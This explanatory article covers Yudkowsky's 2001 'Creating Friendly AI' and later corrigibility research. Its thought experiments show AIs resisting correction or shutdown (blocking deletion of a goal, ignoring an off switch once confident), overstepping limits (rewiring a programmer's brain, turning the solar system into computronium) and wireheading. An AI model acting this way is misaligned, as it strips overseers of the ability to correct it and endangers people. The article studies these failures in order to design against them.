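# Creating Friendly AI (2001): Yudkowsky's first design for a benevolent AI

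## What is Creating Friendly AI, and what problem did it set out to solve?

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a roughly 280-page document on how to build an artificial intelligence that stays benevolent even after it becomes far more capable than its makers. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute published version 1.0 on 15 June 2001, along with the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI, a set of recommendations for developers. *Creating Friendly AI* is about the goal system, meaning whatever in a mind determines what it tries to bring about. Yudkowsky wanted a goal system that would keep an AI benevolent even if the programmers made mistakes in building it.

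The project came out of a mailing-list argument. In September 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) was defending the idea of a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would keep the peace among everyone else, against objections from a subscriber named Samantha Atkins. He opened his post of 14 September by conceding that he would have to drop his other work and write a web page about Friendly AI. That November, Yudkowsky (2000) admitted that he used to be "somewhat cavalier" about the question, mostly because he had assumed that morality was objective. On that assumption, an AI clever enough to discover the true morality would presumably have needed little help from its programmers.

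Yudkowsky planned *Creating Friendly AI* as a small subpaper of a longer work, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, but it outgrew that plan. When Yudkowsky (2001) announced a draft for open commentary on 18 April 2001, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, the subpaper was 740 kilobytes and the rest of the parent work was 360. In *Friendly AI Now Open for Commentary*, a notice on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, he billed the draft as the first specific proposal for the design of a benevolent AI. He made it a separate document in May, and by its launch in June it had reached 909 kilobytes.

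### The assumed future

Yudkowsky had in mind a seed AI, which is built to understand its own design and improve it repeatedly. Each improved version would be better at designing the next. Such an AI could also add hardware and watch its own thoughts in slow motion, and its transistors would run far faster than neurons. Yudkowsky expected the first successful seed AI to improve itself past human intelligence very quickly, an event he called a hard takeoff, and then to develop technologies such as molecular manufacturing. It could then have nearly absolute physical power over the world.

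He thought this the likeliest course of events. But the design does not depend on his being right about that, because he had a separate argument for planning around a hard takeoff, and it turns on the word "conservative". Someone estimating the revenue of a toll bridge is being conservative if they assume half the expected traffic. The engineer of the same bridge is being conservative if they assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky drew up a table of such pairs for AI, from which these four come:

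| Conservative for a forecaster | Conservative for a designer of Friendly AI |
|---|---|
| The AI improves itself slowly and needs human help | The AI redesigns its own mind rapidly, with no human input |
| Months or years to greater-than-human intelligence | Weeks or hours to superintelligence |
| The AI must cooperate with humans to survive | The AI has its own nanotechnology and no need to bargain |
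| Someone can pull the plug if the first version goes wrong | The first version must contain no irrecoverable error |

An AI that stays safe under the assumptions in the right-hand column will probably stay safe under those in the left, but the reverse isn't true. The stakes also differ. A traffic-control AI is responsible for a few million drivers and pedestrians, while an AI with advanced nanotechnology could affect billions of people. Yudkowsky reckoned that, by simple arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of the nanotechnology case should weigh as much as the certainty of the traffic-control case. He said he was not a strictly arithmetical utilitarian, and concluded only that planners should consider stakes as well as probabilities.

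This gave him an argument for people who did not share his forecast. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, for example, seemed to expect an AI that would grow slowly within a human economy. In October 2000 Yudkowsky hoped either to change Goertzel's mind or to get him to agree that the fast case was worth overdesigning for. The same reasoning applied to dates. According to SIAI's short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a conservative prediction for a futurist is that AI will arrive within thirty years, while a conservative prediction for a Friendliness researcher is that Friendly AI will be needed within five. SIAI believed that true AI was possible in ten years, which it admitted was not conservative in the ordinary sense.

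The bridge analogy is weaker than it looks in one respect. A bridge that holds tanks will also hold minivans, because only the load differs. But much of Yudkowsky's design relies on the AI's own intelligence to find and repair faults, so a smarter AI is not harder to make Friendly in every way. He expected a self-modifying AI to have little trouble making its Friendliness robust against bad hardware and buggy code, but allowed that this might be difficult for a "prehuman" one. He was also not sure that any amount of programming or training would carry through if a sufficiently stupid system somehow took off.

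### Friendly and Unfriendly

Friendly AI, with a capital F, means an AI that is advanced enough to make real-world plans and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. The term describes only the AI's behaviour, which could have many causes. A copy of the human instinct for friendship would be one, but Yudkowsky favoured another. Because the definition covers every AI that can make such plans, however intelligent, he also ruled out any method that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or false beliefs. Such methods might work well for a while and then fail completely.

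An Unfriendly AI (Yudkowsky wrote "unFriendly") acts against this standard, but it need not bear anyone ill will. His example is an AI that runs a city's traffic. If its programmers give it only the goal that congestion is bad and punctual arrival is good, it might start running over pedestrians to increase speeds. It would do this because nothing in its goals counts against hitting people, not because it ranks traffic above human life. A Friendly AI in the same job would reduce congestion because people want to get where they are going, as long as this didn't come at someone else's expense, so it would have a reason to spare the pedestrians.

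### Where goals get their value

The two traffic controllers differ in where "reduce congestion" sits in the goal system. The first AI values it for itself, as a supergoal, while the second values it only as a subgoal, because it predicts that reducing congestion will lead to something else. In chess, winning is the supergoal, and a queen matters only because it helps the player win.

Yudkowsky called the value that passes between goals desirability, and gave a small worked example. A mind is considering an action A. It values the future it predicts if it does A at 23.75, and the future without A at 8.94, so it does A. The difference, 14.81, is what A adds. If some event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, E becomes a subgoal with a desirability of 83% of 14.81, or 12.29, without anyone telling the mind that E is good. If the goal that A serves later loses some of its value, so that the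 future with A is worth only 19, then A adds 10.06 and the desirability of E falls to 8.35. The exact decimals are only illustrative, and Yudkowsky doubted that tracking them to nineteen places would add anything to intelligence. But it matters a great deal that value starts at the supergoals and runs backwards along the AI's predictions.

A subgoal is therefore a belief about what causes what. A mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire. Once it learns that water makes sponges wet, it will use water instead, without anyone changing what it wants. Supergoals have no such built-in correction, because the AI does not value them based on a prediction.

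In Yudkowsky's design, Friendliness is the only supergoal. A seed AI would value self-improvement only as a subgoal, because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good later. Programmers might well want the AI to spend most of its early effort on improving itself, and might be tempted to make self-improvement a second supergoal with a higher value than Friendliness. Yudkowsky advised them to ask why they want the AI to focus on self-improvement. If the answer is that a stronger Friendly AI would benefit humanity, they should give the AI that reason, and the right division of effort follows from it.

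Making Friendliness the only supergoal also means that it never has to outweigh other supergoals when they clash, because a plan that does not lead to Friendliness has no desirability to begin with. But since every subgoal derives from Friendliness, if the programmers describe it wrongly, every subgoal inherits the error.

### Content, acquisition and structure

Yudkowsky regarded such errors as nearly certain, so he spent comparatively little effort on what the AI should count as good. He divided the work into three problems: content is getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly, acquisition is making it able to learn what Friendliness is, and structure is building an AI that *wants* to learn it.

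Yudkowsky thought acquisition was probably the hardest of these in absolute terms, but not a problem specific to making AI safe. An AI that can't learn difficult concepts from evidence isn't intelligent enough to need Friendliness, so AI researchers will have to solve most of that problem anyway. A more intelligent AI can also apply more intelligence to working out what its makers meant, but all of this helps only if the AI is trying to work that out. Ordinary AI research wouldn't give it that motive, so he held that structure was the problem unique to Friendly AI. Most of his design concerns structure, especially how an AI could come to treat its own supergoals as possibly mistaken.

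His second reason for concentrating on architecture was that it is finite. Human genes hold a limited amount of information about how to wire the hippocampus, which then stores a lifetime of memories. Similarly, a limited amount of design might let an AI absorb an unlimited amount of moral detail. He suggested that, given a good enough structure, a programmer with no theory of ethics who answered the AI's questions by gut instinct *might* (his emphasis) end up with the same Friendly AI as an expert would. But an AI with no strong initial ideas about which answers to absorb could go wrong in several obvious ways.

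The AI therefore needed some content to start with, and Yudkowsky assumed what he called volition-based Friendliness. The AI should not cause anyone involuntary pain, death or alteration, and should try to do something about these where it sees them happening. It should also try to fulfil people's requests. On this view, death is bad only insofar as someone does not want to die. The attraction is that the AI can leave a great many moral disputes to the individuals concerned. But much depends on what counts as "involuntary". Yudkowsky quoted a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* in which a citizen goes mad and suffers for ages, too damaged to authorise help, because the society's basic design makes intervention without consent impossible. He asked how one defines consent, and whether the citizen could have authorised help in advance. He filed such cases under "fine detail", and said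 that a fully Friendly AI would have to handle any moral question a human could.

Yudkowsky illustrated volition at its furthest extent with the Sysop scenario, in which a superintelligence acts as the operating system for all the matter in human space, making it as impossible to kill or alter someone without permission as to break a law of physics. He thought a Friendly AI would probably choose this, because an aggressor or a torturer would eventually appear among many independent superintelligences. But he classed it as a subgoal that programmers should not write in and that the AI should drop if the prediction behind it proved false.

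### Punching an AI

Many readers would worry first that an AI with that much power might turn on people. Yudkowsky thought this worry came mostly from anthropomorphism, the habit of assuming that any mind works like a human one. To break the habit, he asked what would happen if someone punched an AI in the nose.

A human who is punched in the nose hits back, or makes an effort not to. A young AI would notice that a fist had hit its nose and conclude that it should not stand there next time. A slightly more experienced AI would work out that the human intended the damage, and would politely ask him to change his goal system so that he no longer wanted it. To think of hitting back, an AI starting from nothing would first have to understand that the attacker was aiming at it, and not at its memory chips or the city's traffic. It would then need the concept of an opponent, which it might learn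 from chess. It would still have no reason to strike until it saw that retaliation can deter future attacks by changing what other people expect. Humans skip these steps because evolution gave them the reflex. Yudkowsky argued that machinery with so many interlocking parts does not appear in source code by accident.

Yudkowsky repeatedly met the objection that a self-modifying AI would give itself an instinct to retaliate, because retaliation is sometimes useful and an instinct is faster than a chain of reasoning. He answered partly by comparing hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to prepare its responses beforehand. A processor running at two billion ticks a second has time to recheck its reasons every time, and a reflex would cut its response time by perhaps 1%, or as little as 0.01%. The reflex would also sometimes make the AI retaliate when doing so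 works against its supergoals, so adopting it would be a bad trade by the standard of those supergoals.

Yudkowsky extended the argument to selfishness. Human goals centre on the self because natural selection worked on individuals. An AI's goals would centre on its own welfare only if something made them, so its designers would have no innate selfishness to suppress.

This seems right about instincts, but it shows less about behaviour. In the 2000 debate, Atkins pointed out that any system with goals may come to resist agents who block them, whether or not it evolved. Yudkowsky replied "Precisely", and added that a Friendly AI would remove the interference and leave the humans unharmed, because harming them would defeat its own supergoal. That reply works for an AI with the right supergoal, but an AI with the wrong one could harm people without any instinct for violence, as the traffic controller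 that runs people down does.

Yudkowsky concluded that designers should stop treating the AI as an adversary to be restrained. Restraints make sense only if the AI wants to act against them, and *What is Friendly AI?* compares imposing obedience on a properly designed AI to charging at full speed at a door that is already ajar. If the AI does want to resist, layers of safeguards come too late: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." In the old stories, a djinn can grant the letter of a wish and ruin its spirit because the djinn and the wisher are separate minds. A person who decides to cross the street does not worry about interpreting "cross" as an instruction to pave it over, because the same mind forms the wish and understands it. Yudkowsky therefore wanted programmers to build into the AI whatever produces their own good wishes, instead of giving it a list of carefully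 worded orders.

Yudkowsky still wanted safeguards, because a stray bit of radiation or a programming error could turn the AI into something its present self would regard as Unfriendly. A Friendly AI should want this protection as much as its programmers do, and they could openly ask it to help build the safeguards.

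## How was the AI meant to correct its makers' mistakes?

An AI can help guard against errors in its goals only if it can consider that those goals might be wrong. Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with an AI that has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and is certain of all of them. The programmers decide that G3 was a mistake and try to delete it. The AI predicts that its future self will pursue all three goals if it stops them, but only G1 and G2 if it lets them continue. By its current goals, stopping them scores three out of three and letting them continue scores two, so it blocks the change.

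Subgoals don't cause this problem, because they rest on predictions. The AI expects to find evidence against a prediction only if the prediction is wrong, so it can agree in advance to drop the subgoal if such evidence turns up. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be able to think about its supergoals in the same way.

### "Love thy mommy and daddy"

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with four short dialogues. In each, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer.

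In the first dialogue, the programmer protests that this isn't what he meant by "love". The AI answers that revising its goals would make the copies less likely, and carries on. This is the G3 problem again, because what the programmer meant has no effect on the AI's goals.

The programmer then patches the AI with a higher goal that makes it care what he thinks of its goal system. Now the AI takes his objection seriously. But the patch makes the AI care about his approval and not his reasons for giving it, so the AI concludes that its real aim must be to maximise his satisfaction with its goals, and sets out to rewire his brain so that he will be as satisfied as possible.

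In the third dialogue, the AI regards its goals as the result of what a sane version of the programmer wants. It reasons that if he changes his mind, he has probably learned something, so it agrees to revise its goals, although it has already transformed the Midwest.

The last AI stops to think before it acts because it has got its goals wrong before, and a ten-second delay would do far less harm than obliterating the Midwest by mistake. It asks the person whether he really wants the whole universe turned into copies of himself, and he says no.

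To get this behaviour, Yudkowsky proposed three layers of design, which he called external reference semantics, shaper/anchor semantics and causal validity semantics. "Semantics" here roughly means how the AI interprets its own goals.

### Goals as hypotheses

Under external reference semantics, the AI treats its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside itself. Yudkowsky compared this to the colour of the sky. An AI can change "blue" to "green" in its concept of the sky, but the sky will stay as it was. An AI that aims at "whatever my concept of Friendliness contains" could likewise replace the contents with something easy to achieve, a failure known as wireheading. An AI that aims at the present contents would refuse to do that, but it would also resist improvements. If it aims at what the contents are meant to describe, it has reason to resist tampering and to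 welcome better information.

At first that information comes mostly from programmer affirmations, which are statements by the programmers that the AI treats as evidence. Yudkowsky worked through an example with made-up numbers. The AI is considering some action X and thinks it 90% likely that X is Friendly. It imagines 100,000 possible worlds and divides them according to whether X is Friendly and what the programmer would type in each case:

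| What the programmer types | Worlds where X is Friendly | Worlds where X is unFriendly | What the AI then believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X is Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% likely to be Friendly |
| "X is unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 99.90% likely to be unFriendly |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% likely to be Friendly |

If the programmer types "X is unFriendly", the AI must be in one of 9,009 possible worlds, and X is unFriendly in 9,000 of them. The AI's belief that X is unFriendly rises from 10% to 99.90% because it thinks the programmer would almost never type that sentence if it were false. The AI treats silence as weak consent, since programmers are more likely to remark on things that are wrong.

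The AI also gains a reason to keep listening to its programmers. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. For most decisions this extra doubt makes no difference, because it lowers every option's chances equally, but it matters when one option would cut the AI off from further information. If the AI has a 90% chance of choosing correctly when it asks the programmers and a 50% chance when it doesn't, asking is worthwhile whatever Friendliness turns out to be.

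All of this depends on the programmers being honest. If they label statements 99% certain and one in five proves false, the AI will learn to read "99%" as 80%. They also can't earn its trust by saying they are trustworthy, because untrustworthy programmers would say the same. If the AI reads about human nature and decides there is a 0.2% chance that its makers are hopelessly biased about their own reliability, their word can't raise its confidence in anything above 99.8%. Ordinary mistakes would lower its confidence somewhat, but a deliberate lie about something basic would be much worse, because the AI would have to suspect that they had also lied about its methods for detecting lies and about the source code.

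### Where probabilities fall short

Yudkowsky warned that attaching a probability to each supergoal would not be enough. A program could hold several goals, each with a number attached, and raise or lower the numbers when certain events occur. The programmers may call the numbers probabilities, but the program would behave the same way if they were strengths of desire. Whatever event adjusts the numbers is also likely to become the real goal. If typing "You have been Friendly" is what makes an outcome count as good, the AI has a motive to get those words typed, which is the same problem as in the brain-rewiring dialogue.

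The numbers can work as probabilities only if there is something for the AI to be right or wrong about and it understands why the programmers' words are evidence of it. Under external reference semantics, the AI learns that the programmers know about Friendliness but not how they know. Yudkowsky proposed shaper/anchor semantics as a provisional explanation of how they know.

### Learning the reasons behind an answer

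In one example, programmers tell a traffic AI that vehicle 4,383 should travel at 40 miles per hour, then that vehicle 4,384 should, and so on, one vehicle at a time. An accident stops all the programmers before they have mentioned vehicle 4,145. If the AI treats each order as an isolated fact, it won't know what speed to set for that vehicle. If it asks what caused the orders, it will guess that the programmers had a general rule in mind. It might even hold to that guess if a programmer told it, with only 0.001% confidence, that vehicle 4,145 should travel at 39. The AI would then settle on 40 whether the programmer had typed 39 or 40. Yudkowsky called this convergence, meaning that a system reaches the same result from different starting points.

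Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be able to correct its makers' moral mistakes. He used the term "shaper" for anything that helps cause a person's moral judgements, from an explicit principle such as equality to a habit of thought such as expecting reasons. If someone proposed that an AI should give half weight to requests from people whose surnames begin with P, most listeners would want a reason. If she answered that these people are responsible for 90% of all mime performances, she would be accepting that unequal treatment needs a relevant difference, and making a factual claim that others could check.

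An AI that knows the shapers can therefore correct a judgement without rejecting the values behind it. If a programmer calls something moral because of a sound principle and a false belief, the AI can keep the principle, replace the belief and work out what the programmer should have concluded.

People often can't say why they think something is wrong. For these cases Yudkowsky proposed anchors, which mark a judgement whose causes the AI does not fully know. If the programmers' stated argument against an action fails, the AI should recognize that there may be another, valid reason and look for it. With an ordinary affirmation, the AI trusts the programmers until they explain, but with an anchor it has to find the explanation itself. Yudkowsky considered that explanation a physical fact about what went on in the programmer's head, which a superintelligence could in theory read from a harmless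 brain scan.

This deals with most of what went wrong in the brain-rewiring dialogue. The programmer's approval is evidence only because of what normally causes it, and rewiring his brain would break that connection. Shapers are also causes of the AI's goals, not further goals for it to maximise. Yudkowsky saw a remaining loophole. If the definition of Friendliness depends partly on what humans believe, a badly built AI might change those beliefs to make Friendliness easier to satisfy later.

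### Errors in the design itself

So far the AI can doubt what its makers told it, but not how they built it. Causal validity semantics extends that doubt to its code and goal architecture by having the AI treat both as effects of its makers' intentions. Yudkowsky began with the example of someone who means to type "friendly", sees "frq" on the screen, and deletes the "q" because it did not come from the plan. A bug in the AI's code or a flaw in the design of its goal system is the same kind of error. The AI should ask what its makers would have built if nothing had interfered with their intentions, and rewrite itself to match.

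Yudkowsky suggested using real typing errors to teach the AI how to correct its makers' mistakes. A programmer types "You have been Fierndly", corrects it and explains that her finger slipped. The AI learns to distinguish what she typed from what she meant. Later she corrects a factual mistake in her thinking, and the AI learns that what she meant can be wrong too. Eventually the programmers should be able to tell the AI that causal validity semantics was itself a bad idea, and have it change accordingly.

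The underlying rule is that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the rule has no starting point, because the causes eventually trace back to nothing but chemistry, which has no intentions to be valid. He answered that a rule that invalidates everything also invalidates itself, so the AI would have no reason to apply it that far. He admitted to being "slightly shaky" on this point.

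A mailing-list post of June 2002 gives a better idea of how this would work. Yudkowsky imagined a programmer discussing the four dialogues with an AI called Aileen. The programmer points out that the humans are horrified in all of them, which usually means they have built the AI wrongly. But horror isn't proof, because selfish programmers might be horrified to find that a wiser AI won't make them kings of the world. The selfish programmers would change their minds if they became more intelligent, whereas the programmer who didn't want to be copied across the universe would not.

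Aileen is still less intelligent than a human, so the programmer wants it to give way when people are horrified, even if it can't see how they could be right. Giving way to mistaken programmers is probably a recoverable error, but overruling them when they are right may not be. Aileen objects that the AIs in the dialogues reasoned correctly from bad foundations, and that in their position its own foundations would override this advice. The programmer suggests remembering that any belief might be false, but Aileen replies that such general doubt gives it no reason to favour the programmers in particular. A narrower argument persuades it. All its reasoning depends on its makers' intentions, so if it can validly see that its makers are wrong now, it will probably still be able to see that after going along with them.

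Yudkowsky was "tentatively ready" to call the design structurally inescapable, because the AI should recognise anything he could imagine going wrong as a fallible programmer's mistake. But the AI would already need to understand a great deal to do this, as the dialogue shows. He added that anyone having such a conversation with a real AI would be far behind on teaching it Friendliness.

### Whose morality?

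If the AI works back from its makers' statements to what lies behind them, it needs a stopping point. If it stopped at their personal opinions, it would inherit any prejudices they had. Yudkowsky wanted programmer-independence, meaning that two competent teams with different moral views would end up with the same AI.

In a section called "The Actual Definition of Friendliness", Yudkowsky divided a person into three layers. The deepest contains the complex mental machinery that nearly all humans share. The middle layer contains abilities and emotional strengths, which vary between people along a bell curve. The top layer holds a person's memories and beliefs. In his design, Friendliness should rest on the lower two layers and take nothing from the programmers' own top layer.

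He then imagined adding together all of humanity's shared tendencies. Selfish desires would mostly cancel out, because each favors a different person, while altruism would add up like the light in a laser. If one child wants a whole candy bar and another wants to split it evenly, the fair result is half each, not three-quarters for the child who demanded more. A majority of humanity would decide what counts as fair at this basic level.

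The laser is only an analogy, and people's unpleasant traits probably wouldn't all cancel. Most people defend the punishment of wrongdoers in universal terms, so a taste for harsh punishment might add up just as altruism does. In the 2002 post, Yudkowsky said he was arguing only that some set of shared moral characteristics exists, not for any particular set. He pointed to work by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides on why complex adaptations are almost always common to a whole species. That work supports the existence of shared machinery, but it doesn't show that everyone would arrive at the same morality after correcting their mistakes.

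Yudkowsky did not insist on perfect agreement. He called convergence "sufficient" if it met three conditions:

- It must go at least as far as existing human intuitions do. For example, he thought at least 95% of people would call it unFriendly to exterminate humanity in order to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem.
- The AI must be at least as safe a choice as any living human, or any human mind copied into a computer and enhanced to superintelligence. Any remaining doubt about this should be small compared with the risk of a planetary disaster while people wait for something better.
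- Whatever a particular person could gain or lose from the remaining differences must be tiny compared with what everyone gains.

Yudkowsky considered the objection that morality is subjective, so there is nothing for the AI to converge on. He replied that people who ask "But what if the AI interprets X to mean Y?" always choose a Y they expect everyone to find horrible, so there is at least one target to aim at. He also argued that relativists undermine their own case when they call Friendliness arbitrary, because they rely on their audience's shared dislike of arbitrariness. Even a relativist's moral views depend partly on factual beliefs, which evidence can correct.

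These replies are effective against the claim that any goal is as good as any other. They help less with questions that still divide informed people, which can't be settled by agreeing that extinction is bad. Yudkowsky would have liked a "Meaning of Life that can be explained to a rock", an argument that could persuade a mind with no values at all. He accepted that without one, Friendliness is in an ultimate sense unstable, because an AI that lost its whole philosophy would have no reason to rebuild it. He relied instead on the AI using its philosophy as a whole to judge each part, as a human philosopher does.

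### Does uncertainty keep an AI correctable?

Researchers now call an AI corrigible if it does not resist its makers' attempts to correct it or switch it off. Yudkowsky intended his AI to defer to its programmers only temporarily. A young AI could go along with them even when it thought they were wrong, planning to fix the mistake once it matured. A mature AI would give their morality no more weight than anyone else's. He also expected a superintelligence to cross what he called the Bayesian Boundary, after which it could predict everything its programmers might type and would learn almost nothing from what they actually typed. It would follow what they would have said for valid reasons, whether or not they said it.

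A simple mathematical model, *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), shows why uncertainty helps at first. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to switch it off. Switching off is worth zero. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the problem as one in which only the human knows what the action is worth.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot waits, a perfectly rational human will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, for an expected value of 6. So the robot prefers to leave the off switch working, even though no one gave it a separate goal of obedience.

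But the advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot learns. Once it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9. If the human also makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, waiting is worth only 9.4, and the robot does better by ignoring the human. With the original 60% estimate, waiting for the same human would still have been worth 5.5, compared with 2 for acting. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes both a somewhat rational human and a robot that is uncertain what the human wants, and learning reduces that uncertainty.

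The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as SIAI is now called, later used this point against researchers in Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, who favoured building AIs that are uncertain about human preferences. It called this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is uncertain only about the colour, so it has reason to listen to people about that, but no amount of listening will make it doubt its goal of making paperclips.

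Such an AI may not defer even while it is still learning. If it can foresee that it will one day know the colour and produce the clips better than humans can, it has a reason to avoid being switched off now.

One reply is that the fault lies in the AI's starting assumptions, not in its uncertainty about goals. If the possibilities it considers include the true human values, and it learns properly from evidence, it will be right to stop deferring by the time it does so. It also seems unreasonable to demand that a rational agent keep treating people as better informed after it has learned everything they know. Both points seem correct, but they don't help programmers who are unsure whether they got the starting assumptions right. If those assumptions exclude the truth, the AI will stop deferring while it is still wrong, which is when the programmers most need to be able to correct it. Uncertainty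 about goals can still be useful if the programmers use the time when the AI still defers to them to find such errors.

Causal validity semantics goes further than the off-switch game because it lets the AI doubt both its goals and the method by which it learns them. But the AI still needs a way to decide what its makers really intended and which of their objections are valid. If its way of deciding is faulty, it could predict their protests, classify them as human error and continue. Aileen had raised the same difficulty, and the programmer's answer was to go along with people for now and correct them later. That is good advice for an AI that will eventually judge correctly, but an AI with faulty judgement would make its worst mistakes once it started correcting people.

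## How did the book expect such an AI to fail, and what safeguards did it propose?

Faulty judgement about its makers' intentions is only one way for a Friendly AI to go wrong. Yudkowsky used "failure of Friendliness" for any way an AI comes to act against Friendliness, and called the failure catastrophic if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly. An AI that still wants to be Friendly will help to repair the damage. These are the main failures he discussed:

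| Failure | How it happens | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-malicious mistake | The AI fails at its own goals through ignorance or haste | It drops a refrigerator on a pedestrian | Think further ahead before large actions, and avoid dangerous ones while young |
| Autonomic blindness | Many tiny decisions add up to a large action that no check notices | It wipes part of its memory, block by block | Look for tiny decisions that line up |
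| Subgoal stomp | The AI pursues a subgoal in a way that wrecks the supergoal | The Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe | Recheck the link to the supergoal, and never install a subgoal as a supergoal |
| Habituation | A shortcut outlives the reason for it | At 7:13 pm it gives the time as 6:13 | Record why each shortcut exists |
| Wireheading | The AI alters its measure of success instead of succeeding | A rule in the program Eurisko takes credit for other rules' work | Judge such changes by the present goals |
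| Devil's Contract | The AI satisfies the words of a request and misses its purpose | A golem digs ditches ten miles long | Give the AI the reasons behind the request |

### Mistakes by a well-meaning AI

Yudkowsky worried least about non-malicious mistakes, the errors any mind makes, such as putting on shoes before socks. He expected an AI that wants to be Friendly to notice the bad result, trace its cause and change itself to make that kind of error less likely.

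To avoid dropping a refrigerator on someone, the AI must know that heavy objects fall and injure people, and it must use enough computing power to think ahead. Yudkowsky called the range of consequences it considers its predictive horizon. Pushing a refrigerator out of a third-storey window requires a much longer horizon than opening a bottle of Coke. People recognize this immediately, but he thought an AI might be several orders of magnitude worse at it. He suggested crude tests, such as how many grams of matter an action affects, followed by a thorough check of the finished plan. This was an interim solution, because a late check only partly makes up for ignoring a danger during planning.

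Such tests don't detect autonomic blindness. An AI might never decide to clear the fifth bit throughout its memory, but a million small decisions could each clear it in one 64-kilobyte block, and none would be large enough to trigger a check. Yudkowsky expected developers to solve this before any AI could hurt anyone. If they didn't, they could sample the AI's low-level decisions at random and look for unexpected coordination. They could also make the AI inspect each of its real-world actions, although this might seriously hamper it.

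Yudkowsky illustrated habituation with an error no human would make, because he suspected that human instincts made the usual example, an AI that gets into the habit of surviving, seem persuasive. In his example, a programmer asks the AI for the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53 for eight weeks. One evening she asks at 7:13, and the AI answers "Six-thirteen PM" because the hour has always been six. He expected the AI to regard this as an error and try to prevent it. He worried more about habits that affect how the AI changes its own goals, since those could cause a catastrophic failure, and he wanted the AI to make every such change deliberately and with a very long horizon.

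Yudkowsky described two versions of the Devil's Contract problem, in which a djinn grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want. In the diabolic version, the AI has its own goals and interprets a request in whatever way serves them. In the golemic version, the AI has no such goals but can't tell which interpretations the person would accept, so it picks one more or less at random. Better understanding would fix the golemic AI's problem but make the diabolic AI more dangerous.

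If an AI could do real damage before it was intelligent enough to avoid these errors, Yudkowsky wanted it to refrain from dangerous actions, for years if necessary. People take risks partly because they compete with other risk-takers, and he thought an AI could be more patient. But a team competing with another might not let it wait.

### The Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe

In one failure scenario, a user asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved in 2001. To get more computing power, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computronium (matter arranged to compute) and exterminates humanity in the process. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky may have thought of a version of this first, according to the Alignment Forum wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*.

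Yudkowsky saw two ways this could happen. In the first, the AI is Friendly and wants the proof only because someone asked for it. Destroying the solar system would defeat that purpose by killing the person who asked. The AI would do it only if its predictive horizon was too short or it didn't know enough to foresee the result. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely, because the amount of matter involved would be enough to trigger a careful check, and an AI intelligent enough to dismantle planets should notice that Earth is inhabited.

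In the second, the programmers make proving the hypothesis a supergoal, perhaps the only one. For them it was a subgoal. They wanted a proof for someone to read, and they didn't want it badly enough to kill six billion people. The AI's goal includes none of this, and greater intelligence won't help, because the plan contains no mistake by the AI's own standard. Yudkowsky called the programmers' error "sheer gibbering stupidity", but he often met milder versions among people who wanted to control AIs. They took something they valued for a reason and proposed making it absolute to leave no loopholes. This removes the context the AI would need to interpret the goal sensibly.

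In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof with the company's model Claude, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that computers can check. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on it and confirmed every step.

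The task evidently didn't require a solar system's worth of hardware, but the AI in the second version might have used that much anyway. If it valued only a correct proof, it could keep adding computers to rule out the last tiny chance of an error. Yudkowsky argued more generally that an AI will convert everything to serve its goal, even if the gain is extremely small, unless it has another goal that counts against doing so.

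### Subgoals that most goals share

Acquiring more computing hardware is a convergent subgoal, one that serves many different supergoals and so appears without anyone designing it. The most obvious convergent subgoal is to become more effective. Survival is another, because an AI with a goal usually benefits if the future contains a capable agent that shares it. Yudkowsky pointed out that a newcomer from the star Aldebaran with the same goal would do just as well as the AI itself.

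Yudkowsky welcomed some convergent subgoals, including self-improvement and curiosity. He wanted the AI to avoid turning human bodies into computronium and protecting its current supergoals from change. External reference semantics was meant to prevent the latter.

Yudkowsky nevertheless wrote that convergent subgoals "are not a killer problem for Friendly AI". Even if a subgoal would serve most other goals, an AI has no reason to pursue it when it would defeat the AI's own supergoal. For example, an AI whose supergoal is to end its own existence will not try to survive. An AI that has permanently finished its task has no further use for survival, and he speculated that it might then fall idle, pursue some leftover subgoal or act at random.

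In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI would tend to protect itself, acquire resources and preserve its goals, unless its designers counteracted these drives. His list closely resembles Yudkowsky's, and neither man thought the AI would need instincts to behave in these ways. They differ mainly in emphasis, with Omohundro presenting the drives as something designers must plan around and Yudkowsky, in 2001, treating them as manageable once the supergoal is right.

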